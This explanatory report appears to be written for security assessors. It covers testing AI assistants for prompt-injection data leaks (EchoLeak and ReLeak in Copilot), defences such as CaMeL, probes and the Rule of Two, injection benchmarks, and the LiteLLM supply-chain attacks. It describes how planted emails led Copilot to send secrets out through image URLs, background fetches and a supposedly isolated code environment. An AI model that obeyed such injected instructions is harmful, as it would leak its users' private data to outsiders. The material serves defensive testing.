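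A software inventory, or bill of materials, would have shown nothing wrong. It lists a system's components and their versions so that a company can check where they came from and whether they have known flaws. Every component of Copilot would have passed as genuine. Even after the disclosure, a customer would have had no version to look up, because Microsoft runs Copilot as a service, and GCVE shows a dash for the affected version.

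A test of factual accuracy would have missed the flaw too. Testers who asked about a project's latest milestone could have checked Copilot's answer against the project file and found it correct and supported. The stolen data would have been in an image URL that they had no reason to read. The theft also depended on Copilot's accuracy, since an invented password would have been useless to the attacker.

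### Testing with marked secrets

Willison, commenting on Ravia's report, attributes EchoLeak to what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. He had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. A test has to combine all three conditions, because a system can pass a check on any one of them and still leak data.

Testers can start with the private data. They create a document that only a test employee can read and put a made-up secret in it, such as a project code that exists nowhere else. If the secret turns up outside the company, it can only have come from that document. Using a different secret in each file, mailbox and chat shows which of them leaked.

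The testers then plant instructions in every channel through which an outsider's text can enter. Microsoft mentions emails, shared documents, web pages and the results of tool calls, as well as images, audio and video for models that accept them. Each instruction is to send the secret to a server the testers own. The test employee asks the assistant ordinary questions on many subjects, because a planted email tests the assistant only if a search retrieves it.

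Testers then check everywhere that output can go, including the links and images in each answer, any files or messages the assistant creates, and the browser's traffic. The most important place to check is their own server, which records requests even from cloud services whose traffic they can't see. They should count any unexpected contact as a failure, even if it contains no readable secret, because an attacker can encode the data. Testers can't detect every leak with marked secrets. In one that Microsoft describes, the model either calls a tool or doesn't, and an outsider who can observe the effect learns the answer to one yes-or-no question without any text leaving the company.

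| Stage | Safeguard in Copilot | What testers record |
|---|---|---|
| An outside email enters the mailbox | Spam and malware filters | Whether the planted email arrived |
| A search adds it to the model's input | XPIA classifiers | How many questions brought it up, and how often the classifiers blocked it |
| The model applies it to internal documents | The employee's access permissions | How often the model followed it |
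| The answer reaches the screen | Removal of outside links | How many answers contained the secret or an outside address |
| The browser or another service contacts an address | List of approved sites | Whether anything reached the testers' server |
| The employee reads the answer | Copilot's list of sources | Whether the planted email was on the list |

This test would have caught EchoLeak only if the testers were persistent. Copilot's classifiers would probably have blocked a stock injection, and its filter would have removed an ordinary link. Aim's team had months to find a gap in each safeguard. A shorter assessment can learn much of this by testing the safeguards separately. Microsoft could have switched off the classifiers in a test system to see what the other safeguards stopped. A customer can't do that, but the test employee can directly ask Copilot for an answer that includes an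 image from the testers' server. If the server receives a request, an attacker who gets an injection past the classifiers could use the same route.

Separate counts for each stage remain useful after a fix. Suppose the wholesaler's assessors ask 200 questions, and the search returns the planted email for 120 of them. The model follows the email's instructions in 30 of those cases, or a quarter, and only the safeguards on its output keep data from reaching the server. A report that gave only the number of leaks would make the system look secure and omit the model's 30 failures.

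Copilot seems to have been in roughly this position after the EchoLeak fix. In June 2026, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described an attack on its enterprise edition that needed a single click. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more that needed none. Simonovich's team, now part of the security company Cato Networks, also found EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, all three attacks again began with an email that Copilot treated as an instruction, but the data left by new routes. In one, Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched an image address that contained the data. In another, Copilot put such an address in a document, and a Microsoft background service opened it. In the third, Copilot ran code that reached the internet from an environment meant to have no outside connection.

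These attacks were also demonstrations. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports no evidence of real attacks, although its headline suggests a criminal campaign. Microsoft had patched all three flaws by mid-November. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has an interest in that conclusion because it sells protection against such attacks, but three new ways to get data out of the same product are good evidence for it. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that, through the document route, data could leave after the chat had ended, so testers who stopped checking their server at that point could have missed the leak and recorded a pass.

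## CaMeL: limiting what an injected instruction can do

EchoLeak and the three later attacks on Copilot all began with the model following instructions in a stranger's email. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks developers may never be able to prevent this step completely, although they can prevent SQL injection. Once a database receives commands and data separately, SQL injection fails no matter how often an attacker tries it. A defence that works on a language model's input can only make each attempt less likely to succeed.

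He also fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, as companies build language models into most of their software. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them, and it took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The stranger who emailed the wholesaler can't write to customers in the company's name, but the assistant can. In ordinary software, developers can fix this flaw by making the deputy check whose request it is carrying out. A language model can't make that check reliably, so he calls it "inherently confusable". Designers should assume that it will sometimes obey the wrong person, and use ordinary code to limit what it can do when that happens. If a company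 can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

### Training models to resist

The companies that train models partly agree, but they also think training can make successful attacks very rare. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against injections written by an automated attacker, GPT-Red, while preserving its ability to finish legitimate tasks. On OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means successful attacks fell from about 38 in every thousand to about two.

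Anthropic also puts detectors around its Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes "probes" that inspect the result of each tool call before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. A separate classifier blocks dangerous tool calls issued by the model. Anthropic reasons that an attacker would have to defeat both. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack, and he advises buyers to distrust any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

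People also disagree about whether the remaining failures could ever reach zero. The security writer Bruce Schneier says prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case, though he grants that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A reader commenting on his post, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), objected that the paper he relied on concerns jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. David C's argument allows for that possibility, since he writes about current models. Better training scores are little evidence either way. They show that the failure rate can become small, but a company choosing a model today needs to know how small the rate is and how persistent an attacker it holds against.

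### AgentDojo: usefulness and attack success

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for agents that is now commonly used to compare defences. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools between them. Each setting has user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and injection tasks, which are goals an attacker might have. In the bank, for example, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The researchers put the attacker's text in something the agent will read during the user's task, such as an email, a web page or the bill itself.

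Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The bank's 16 user tasks and nine injection tasks make 144 cases, and the four settings together make 629. They then use ordinary code to check the simulated mailbox or bank account and see what the agent did. They chose not to have a language model judge the results because a good enough injection might take over the judge as well.

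The agent gets separate scores for usefulness and security. Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks it completes without an attack, and utility under attack is the share of the 629 attack cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker asked. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Any one of these scores can mislead on its own. For example, an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, and an incompetent agent has a rate close to zero. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

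In those first results, which are now out of date, no model completed as many as 66% of the tasks, even without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues also warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, so they designed AgentDojo to let other researchers add new attacks. In adaptive tests since then, attackers who knew the defence and adjusted to it have beaten defences that looked strong against fixed examples.

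### Fifteen attempts, then two hundred

Gray Swan, which runs public competitions in attacking AI systems, has turned the winning attacks into a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. It covers coding, tool use and computer use, where the model operates a computer through its screen as a person would. Anthropic and OpenAI both published results in September 2026, on sets of about 1,800 attacks. The results show the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

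| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The number of attempts matters because a stranger can send the wholesaler fifteen emails as easily as one. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In July, according to Schneier on Security, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% within fifteen. The formula would give about 38%, and the actual figure is probably lower because the failures cluster in certain scenarios. If a model always failed in 3% of scenarios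 and never in the rest, fifteen attempts would do no better than one. An average can therefore hide a task where the model is weak. For Fable 5.1 that task is computer use, where the failure rate within fifteen attempts was 4.1%, against 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use.

Comparing figures from different months is risky. Opus 5 scored 2.0% at fifteen attempts in July and 4.8% in September. Between those months, the reported benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic began testing with some of its general safety classifiers on.

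Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from its failures. Anthropic reports Shade's results on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The newest version succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 56.87% of attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With the probes switched on, it succeeded in 12.80% of attempts, but still at least once in 36 scenarios. So the probes cut successful attempts by more than three quarters but hardly reduced the number of scenarios in which a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. Against Opus 5, Shade succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, with or without the probes. The Decoder's headline two months earlier, that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection for browsers, was based on a different test with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on.

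Anthropic considers the Shade test highly permissive towards the attacker, since a real attacker rarely knows the exact system and risks detection with every attempt. This is fair if someone is monitoring the system. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will usually need to refine an attack before it works. However, the test is lenient to the model in one respect, because Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models and runs it unchanged on new ones. An attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

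In the newer coding test, Shade's injections against Fable 5.1 succeeded only when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place. This happens when Anthropic's classifier, which stops the model from helping with cyberattacks, blocks a request. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The safeguard against misuse had passed the work to a model that was easier to inject. An assessor would discover this only by testing the product as customers receive it. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early testing showed about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks, so fewer requests should end up with Opus 4.8.

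In February, the weak point was computer use rather than coding. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, whereas in computer use 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. By September, attacks by Shade succeeded in only two of 2,800 computer-use attempts against Fable 5.1, and coding had become the weak point. The models and the attackers both differed between these tests, and the February coding result may partly reflect the attacker's limits. In a browser test with ten attempts at each of 110 environments, Fable 5.1 failed 2.64% of the time without safeguards and never with all of them on. The second result puts a likely upper limit on the true failure rate but doesn't prove that it is zero.

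### How CaMeL runs a task

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. They assumed that an injection will fool the model, so they designed CaMeL to limit what a fooled model can affect. It separates the order of steps in a task from the information that passes through them, so that untrusted text can supply information but can't add a step. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's components.

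A "privileged" language model sees only the user's request and the list of available tools, and uses them to write a plan as a short program. It never reads emails, web pages or the results of tool calls, so an injection in any of them can't reach it.

Some steps require reading untrusted text, for instance to find a date in an email. The program calls a "quarantined" model to read the text and return the requested item. This model may well follow an instruction hidden in the text, but it cannot call any tools.

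An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may receive it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against policies, which are rules the system's developers wrote in code. If the call breaks a policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

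Suppose a clerk at the wholesaler types, "Send Harbour Foods the invoice they ask about in their latest email." The privileged model writes a five-step program that finds the latest email from Harbour Foods, uses the quarantined model to extract the invoice number from it, fetches that invoice, looks up the customer's address in the ledger and sends the invoice there.

The latest email is from a stranger posing as Harbour Foods. It contains an invoice number and an instruction to send the wholesaler's customer list to an outside address. An ordinary assistant, in which the same model reads the email and calls the tools, might follow the instruction. In CaMeL, the quarantined model reads the instruction, but the program accepts only a number from that model as the invoice number. The plan has no step that opens the customer list, and the email cannot add one.

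By the time the program reaches the last step, the interpreter holds these labels:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | The outside email, as read by the quarantined model | The clerk and the email's sender |
| Invoice | The accounts system, selected by that number | Accounts staff and the customer named on the invoice |
| Address | The customer ledger | Accounts staff and the customer concerned |

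The wholesaler's email policy requires every recipient to be entitled to everything in the message. Harbour Foods is entitled to its own invoice, so the email goes out to the real customer.

The stranger could try a competitor's invoice number instead. The program would fetch that invoice, but its label doesn't list Harbour Foods as a permitted recipient, so the interpreter would stop the outgoing email. If the clerk had asked the assistant to use whatever address the stranger's email gave, the stranger could supply their own. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* has a similar example. The plan would run until the final check, where the interpreter would find that the address isn't on the invoice's list of permitted recipients. Nobody has to recognise the stranger's email as an attack in either case.

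### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

CaMeL's developers report in the revised 2025 version of their paper that the system solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in force, about one-twelfth fewer than an undefended system, which solved 84%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls the performance comparable and says that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the prompt injection attacks in the benchmark.

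The loss could be larger in offices where people want an assistant to follow somebody else's instructions. A clerk might say, "Do what the supplier's email says to register for their new portal." The privileged model can't read the email, so it can't plan the registration. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, includes helpful instructions from third parties, along with longer tasks and plans that must change midway. *StepGuard* (2026) uses both AgentDyn and AgentDojo to test another approach, in which a separate guard model examines each step before a tool runs. Unlike CaMeL's planner, a guard model can judge whether a supplier's instructions are reasonable, but an attacker can try to fool the guard model.

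The wholesaler would also have to write policies on who may receive each kind of document, and update them as customers change their names, merge or hire outside accountants. A policy that is too loose lets an attack through, while one that is too strict interrupts the clerk so often that they start approving everything.

The interpreter also has weaknesses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on adapting the design for companies, points out that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, which still has features that make it hard to prove where information can flow. For example, errors can decide which step runs next. If a secret value causes an error, anyone who can see the program behave differently as a result learns something about the secret. The paper proposes using a purpose-built language instead, with simple conditions and loops that are certain to end.

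CaMeL's most serious gap for the wholesaler is that it doesn't stop false content. When a customer asks which account to pay, CaMeL's plan would be to search for payment details, have the quarantined model extract the account number, and send it to the customer. If the search returns the stranger's email, the quarantined model may return the stranger's number. The plan would be unchanged, and a policy about who may receive data wouldn't block the reply, because the number isn't secret and it goes to the person who asked. This would happen even if the email contained only a false statement and no instruction.

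Checking outgoing account numbers against the ledger would catch the stranger's number, and the labels make this policy easy to enforce because they record where the number came from. They help less with the invented euro number, because a label records which documents the quarantined model read but doesn't show whether it copied from them correctly. If the model read the ledger and made up a number anyway, the label would still list the ledger as a source. To be safe, the program would have to use ordinary code instead of the language model to copy the number from the ledger.

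Customers are also awkward to fit into CaMeL, which treats the user's request as trusted. This suits a clerk, but if the wholesaler trusted a customer's email in the same way, the customer could ask for a competitor's invoices and only the policies could prevent their release.

### Least privilege, approval and the Rule of Two

A company can get part of CaMeL's protection without building an interpreter by applying least privilege, which means giving each component only the data and actions its task needs. If the wholesaler's assistant can't open the customer list, no injection can make it send the list to anyone. David C favours a version for language models that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's, so an assistant that has read a stranger's email may do only what the company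 would let a stranger do. This rule is hard to use in practice, because one stranger's email in the search results would stop the assistant from replying to a genuine customer. CaMeL blocks less legitimate work because it restricts individual values and lets the rest of the task continue.

Sandboxing confines an agent to part of a computer or network. It limits damage to files and systems but offers only coarse protection against data theft. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if the sandbox allows email, an injected agent can put sensitive data into a plausible email. CaMeL checks each message and takes its contents into account.

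Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb for deciding when an agent needs supervision. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

Under Meta's rule, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what an agent does if it needs all three properties. Meta credits Willison's "lethal trifecta" as an inspiration, but the trifecta's third element covers only sending data out, while Meta's third property also includes changing things. An agent that could delete the wholesaler's invoices or pay a false one, but couldn't contact an outsider, would fall outside the trifecta and still need supervision under Meta's rule.

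Meta gives the example of an email assistant much like the wholesaler's. Its developers could let it read only emails from trusted senders, remove its access to private data, or require a person to approve any draft to an untrusted recipient. The wholesaler can't restrict senders, because its customers are outsiders, and without private data the assistant couldn't answer their questions. The remaining option is approval, and at 2,000 payment questions a year, a clerk would have about eight drafts to check each working day.

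Approval works only if the clerk compares the account number with the ledger. Meta cautions that people may confirm a warning without reading it. It also says that the rule doesn't sufficiently protect against hallucinations, or against what it calls lower-consequence results of injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. That ranking is wrong for a wholesaler telling customers where to send money, because a false account number in the response can send a payment to the wrong account.

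It also matters whether software enforces the approval or the model has to remember to ask. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a written policy on when to stop and get the user's consent, and tested the policy on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The tests didn't involve injection, but they show how much such a policy helps. With the policy, unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Those by GPT-6 Astra fell only from 6.8% to 4.3%, and its data leaks didn't fall (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). A payment system that blocks any transfer without a recorded approval wouldn't depend on the model's judgement about when to ask.

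### What products use by late 2026

The protections that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in their September system cards mostly consist of models checking other models. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now starts in "auto mode" by default, which combines the probes with the classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, runs the probes whether or not auto mode is on. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has Auto-review, in which a second model decides whether certain commands may run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's consent policy is also on by default. Customers can use these products with little setup and don't have to write a policy for each kind of document, which may explain why developers chose this approach first. In David C's terms, these protections reduce the likelihood of a successful injection, but a company still has to decide what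 the agent could do after one.

The stricter controls tend to be optional. The security company Sophos reports that OpenClaw, another agent, can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, which limits their access to the rest of the machine, but only if the user turns this on. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the container isn't a perfect boundary. An assessor who knows only which agent a company uses therefore doesn't know whether a sandbox is on, which tools the agent may call without approval, or which model answers when a classifier blocks the first one.

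## LiteLLM: a trusted package replaced with a malicious version

CaMeL's interpreter and the wholesaler's ledger check are ordinary software, and they protect a company only if nobody has tampered with them or the packages they depend on. On 24 March 2026, a criminal group known as TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free package that connects applications to language models. The added code stole passwords and keys from the machines that ran it, without needing to influence a model.

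Every model provider has its own format for requests and answers. LiteLLM translates between them, so a developer can write a request once in OpenAI's format and send it to any of more than 100 models, according to its documentation. Developers can load LiteLLM into a program as a library or run it as a gateway, a server that handles model requests for a whole company. A gateway needs the company's API keys, which identify the company to providers and let anyone who holds them run up charges.

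Microsoft (2026) describes break-ins at gateways that companies had left open to the internet. The intruders could access provider keys, the keys a gateway issues to its own users, and the connection details of its database. They probably exploited flaws in the software. An attacker whose code is inside the package doesn't need a flaw, because the code runs with the permissions of the program that loaded it and can read whatever that program can.

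### From a security scanner to a publishing token

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, Aqua Security's free scanner for known software vulnerabilities. Aqua had disclosed an earlier intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it didn't revoke all the old ones at once. As Aqua explains in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials during the few days the replacement took.

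On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), they also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. A tag labels one state of the code, and anyone who controls the repository can move it, so developers who requested an older, safe version by its tag received the attackers' code.

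LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy as part of building each release. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain what went wrong from their position as the company's chief executive and chief technology officer. The build system downloaded whichever version of Trivy was current. Every step, from testing to publication, shared one environment, and that environment held the tokens for publishing to PyPI as fixed values that any program in it could read. The scanner had no need to publish anything, but it could read the token that allowed it. (A compromise like this can also begin with a prompt injection in the build system, as it did at Cline.)

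The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded two versions directly to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 at 10:52. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports that neither version had a matching tag or release in the project's GitHub repository, where the source code stayed clean.

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway part of the package and ran only when a program loaded that part, so it did not affect developers who used LiteLLM only as a library. Version 1.82.8 added a type of file that Python processes every time it starts, so the code ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM. The standard installer, pip, is a Python program, and FutureSearch concluded that installing the package was enough to trigger the theft. The malware gathered cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys and the contents of configuration files, encrypted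 them and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also installed a second program that kept checking the attackers' server for more code to run.

A bug exposed the attack. The startup file launched a new Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until the computer ran out of resources. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, reported the attack after this happened on his machine.

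### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious packages were on PyPI for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch reports that PyPI quarantined them at 11:25, 46 minutes after the first upload. NHS England's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives the time as 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload.

PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its record should be given the most weight. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The first user report reached PyPI 1 hour 19 minutes after upload, well past LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes. The download counts also support PyPI's timeline. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in the first 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. If the quarantine had come at 11:25, the two totals should have been about the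 same.

NHS England's time is still 15 to 30 minutes later than PyPI's figure implies, depending on which upload PyPI counted from, and nobody has explained the difference. A company checking its own records doesn't need to resolve this, because LiteLLM advises treating any unpinned installation between 10:39 and 16:00 as suspect, and PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00.

GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, still repeated the shorter figure in August. An assessor who relied on that figure would clear a server that installed LiteLLM at noon.

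### Downloads, dependent packages and stolen files

Download totals don't show how many victims there were, since one build server may fetch the same package dozens of times a day. They are better evidence of how people install software. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute, and the malicious versions averaged about 780 a minute. PyPI infers from this that 40% to 50% of installations simply took the newest version.

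FutureSearch also examined the 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a dependency. At the time of the attack, 2,054 of them (88%) would have accepted a malicious version. Most of these, 1,388, specified only a minimum version. Another 383 set a maximum that was too high to exclude the malicious versions, and 283 set no limit. Of the remaining packages, 209 named an exact safe version and 74 set a maximum low enough to exclude the malicious ones.

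The 88% measures exposure, because a compromise still required somebody to install one of these packages during those hours. It also omits packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package. The wholesaler's developers could have received LiteLLM with a toolkit for building agents without ever choosing it. Library authors have a reason to set loose version limits, since two libraries that require different exact versions of a third can't work in the same program. Setting exact versions is therefore mainly the job of whoever builds the finished application.

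Evidence of actual theft came in August, when two security companies obtained files that the attackers had collected. Hudson Rock analysed an archive of 153 gigabytes and 433,909 files. It traced 118,829 of the captures, which contain settings and secrets copied from build servers, to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK linked a dataset of about the same size to more than 2,500 organisations, though The Hacker News (2026) cautions that this is not a count of victims. (TechRadar turned the 434,000 files into 434,000 compromised build pipelines.)

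The true number could be higher or lower. A company's name in a captured file doesn't prove that anyone used its credentials, and the name may be the wrong one. In one case GitGuardian describes, an email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. But many captures contain passwords and nothing that identifies their owner, so nobody can warn the companies concerned. Some of the stolen keys still worked in August. The researcher Kevin Beaumont found several that worked even though the organisation they belonged to insisted it had replaced them.

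### Why the official Docker image escaped

Many companies run LiteLLM from a Docker image, which bundles an application with everything it needs to run. LiteLLM's maintainers built the official image from a list of exact dependency versions and didn't take the LiteLLM package itself from PyPI, so the malicious upload never entered the image. A company that built its own image that day using the newest LiteLLM from PyPI would have included the malware.

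The image was safe because of the route by which its contents arrived, and in October attackers took over that route as well.

### A valid signature on a malicious release

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. By its own account, it began running security scans in isolation and publishing releases from a separate repository. It adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a particular build process and issues it a short-lived token for each one. It also began signing its Docker images. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish.

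On 21 October 2026 this process released a malicious version, 1.107.0. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that it stayed on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. It had about 49,000 downloads, according to figures from the security company Wiz reported in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). This time the official Docker images contained the malware too.

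An analysis on 23 October replaced the company's first account of the break-in, which was partly wrong. On 27 May somebody accidentally put a file containing an administrator's key for an internal service into a public repository. The team deleted the file about three hours later but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the service and stole a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. The attacker then used that token to steal two more from other engineers.

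Early in the week of the 21 October release, LiteLLM relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could together start and approve a release. The attacker had the tokens to act as both. The owner's token also let the attacker turn off the protection on the release instructions and point them at a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm".

LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. To sign a file, a publisher runs a calculation on its contents with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The calculation works equally well on malware. LiteLLM's own system had signed the October image, so a customer who checked it would have found a valid signature from LiteLLM.

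Build provenance offers more to check because it records which source code and process produced a file. The build records for the October image named the lookalike repository as the source. Software that required an exact match with the expected repository name would have rejected the image, but a person skimming the record could easily have missed a hyphen. This check would not have caught malware that the attacker had put into the genuine repository, because the provenance would have been correct.

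In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, which ties each signature to the identity of the build process that made it. This leaves no stored key to steal, but it wouldn't have stopped the October release, because the attacker didn't need to steal the key.

### What each control would have done

| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version pin | Keeps both versions out unless someone updates that day | The same for the package; no help to users of the "latest" image |
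| Hash check | Adds little, because the attackers used new version numbers | Keeps the old image in place when a tag moves |
| Three-day delay | Keeps both versions out | Keeps the package out |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Leave no lasting token for the scanner to steal | Already in use; the attacker ran the release process itself |
| Signature check | Nothing to check, as LiteLLM wasn't yet signing releases | Passes |
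| Provenance check | Finds no build that matches the upload | Finds the wrong repository behind the image |
| Bill of materials | Helps locate affected machines | Helps locate affected machines |
| Prompt, complete revocation of keys | At Aqua, might have prevented the attack; for users, limits what thieves can do | At LiteLLM, closes the way in |

A pin is an instruction to install one exact version. It would have protected LiteLLM itself in March, since Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* confirms that the build fetched Trivy without one. But a tag can be moved to different code, and developers who had pinned Trivy's add-on by its tag got the malicious code when that happened. Pinning by hash avoids this, because a hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. A lock file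 lists the exact version and hash of every dependency, direct and indirect, and the installer refuses anything that doesn't match. PyPI warns that a list of versions without hashes is not a lock file. Neither hashes nor lock files protect a developer who updates to a malicious version and records its hash, because the installer will then accept only that version.

Waiting before adopting a new release would have worked well against both attacks. PyPI gives a three-day delay as an example, and it removed the malicious files within three hours each time. The wholesaler, which installs updates overnight, could set such a delay with one line in a configuration file. The main drawback is that urgent fixes also arrive late, which matters because Microsoft has observed attackers exploiting ordinary flaws in LiteLLM gateways. PyPI recommends pairing the delay with a scanner that lets security updates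 through.

If everybody waited before installing new releases, some malware could go unnoticed for longer. A user raised the alarm in March after their computer failed, and without the bug that caused the failure, the malware might have gone unnoticed for more than three days. But PyPI also relies on researchers who scan new uploads without installing them for actual use. Their reports triggered an automatic quarantine three days later, when the same group compromised a telephony package called telnyx. A delay gives these researchers time to find malware, but it doesn't protect users from code the researchers fail to recognise as malicious.

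FutureSearch argues that Trusted Publishing would have prevented the March attack, and *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, says it "eliminates the attack vector entirely". Trusted Publishing would certainly have removed the token that the scanner stole. But while every build step shared one environment, a malicious scanner might still have obtained a short-lived token during a release and used it immediately, so LiteLLM also needed to isolate the scanner. By October LiteLLM had done both, but the system still relied on people's accounts, and the attacker gained control of those.

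A bill of materials prevents nothing by itself. It saves time once the news breaks, because a company can search for LiteLLM 1.82.8 instead of asking every team whether they use it. The list for a finished product can have an awkward gap, however. Trivy was a tool that LiteLLM's developers used to build their software and no part of the software itself, so an inventory of what LiteLLM shipped needn't have mentioned it. A company has to keep a separate inventory of its build tools. (Some inventories also cover models, whose files raise problems of their own.)

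Both attacks depended on credentials that Aqua had failed to revoke before March and LiteLLM had failed to revoke before October. Rotating credentials means issuing new ones and making sure the old ones stop working. If a company enters new keys on a machine that is still infected, the malware can take those too. GitGuardian therefore advises companies that ran the October version to rebuild the affected systems from trusted files, then revoke the exposed keys from a clean machine. Uninstalling LiteLLM isn't enough, because the startup files can remain, and even running the installer to look for the package would start the malware again.

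### How an assessor tests for this

An assessor first finds out what the company installs. The developers' list names only the packages they chose, so the assessor also needs the full tree of dependencies and the tools on build servers and developers' laptops. For each package or tool, it helps to note who publishes it, whether the company has pinned its version and which credentials it could read. If a scanner can read a publishing token, that access is a finding even if the scanner is genuine.

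The assessor can then test whether the version rules work by publishing a harmless new version of one of the company's own packages in a private test registry and running the normal build. If the build includes the new version without anyone having approved it, a malicious version could have got in the same way. The assessor can also put a fake cloud key on the build server as an alarm, much like the marked secrets in a test for data leaks. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, so any attempt to use it suggests that something on the server is stealing credentials.

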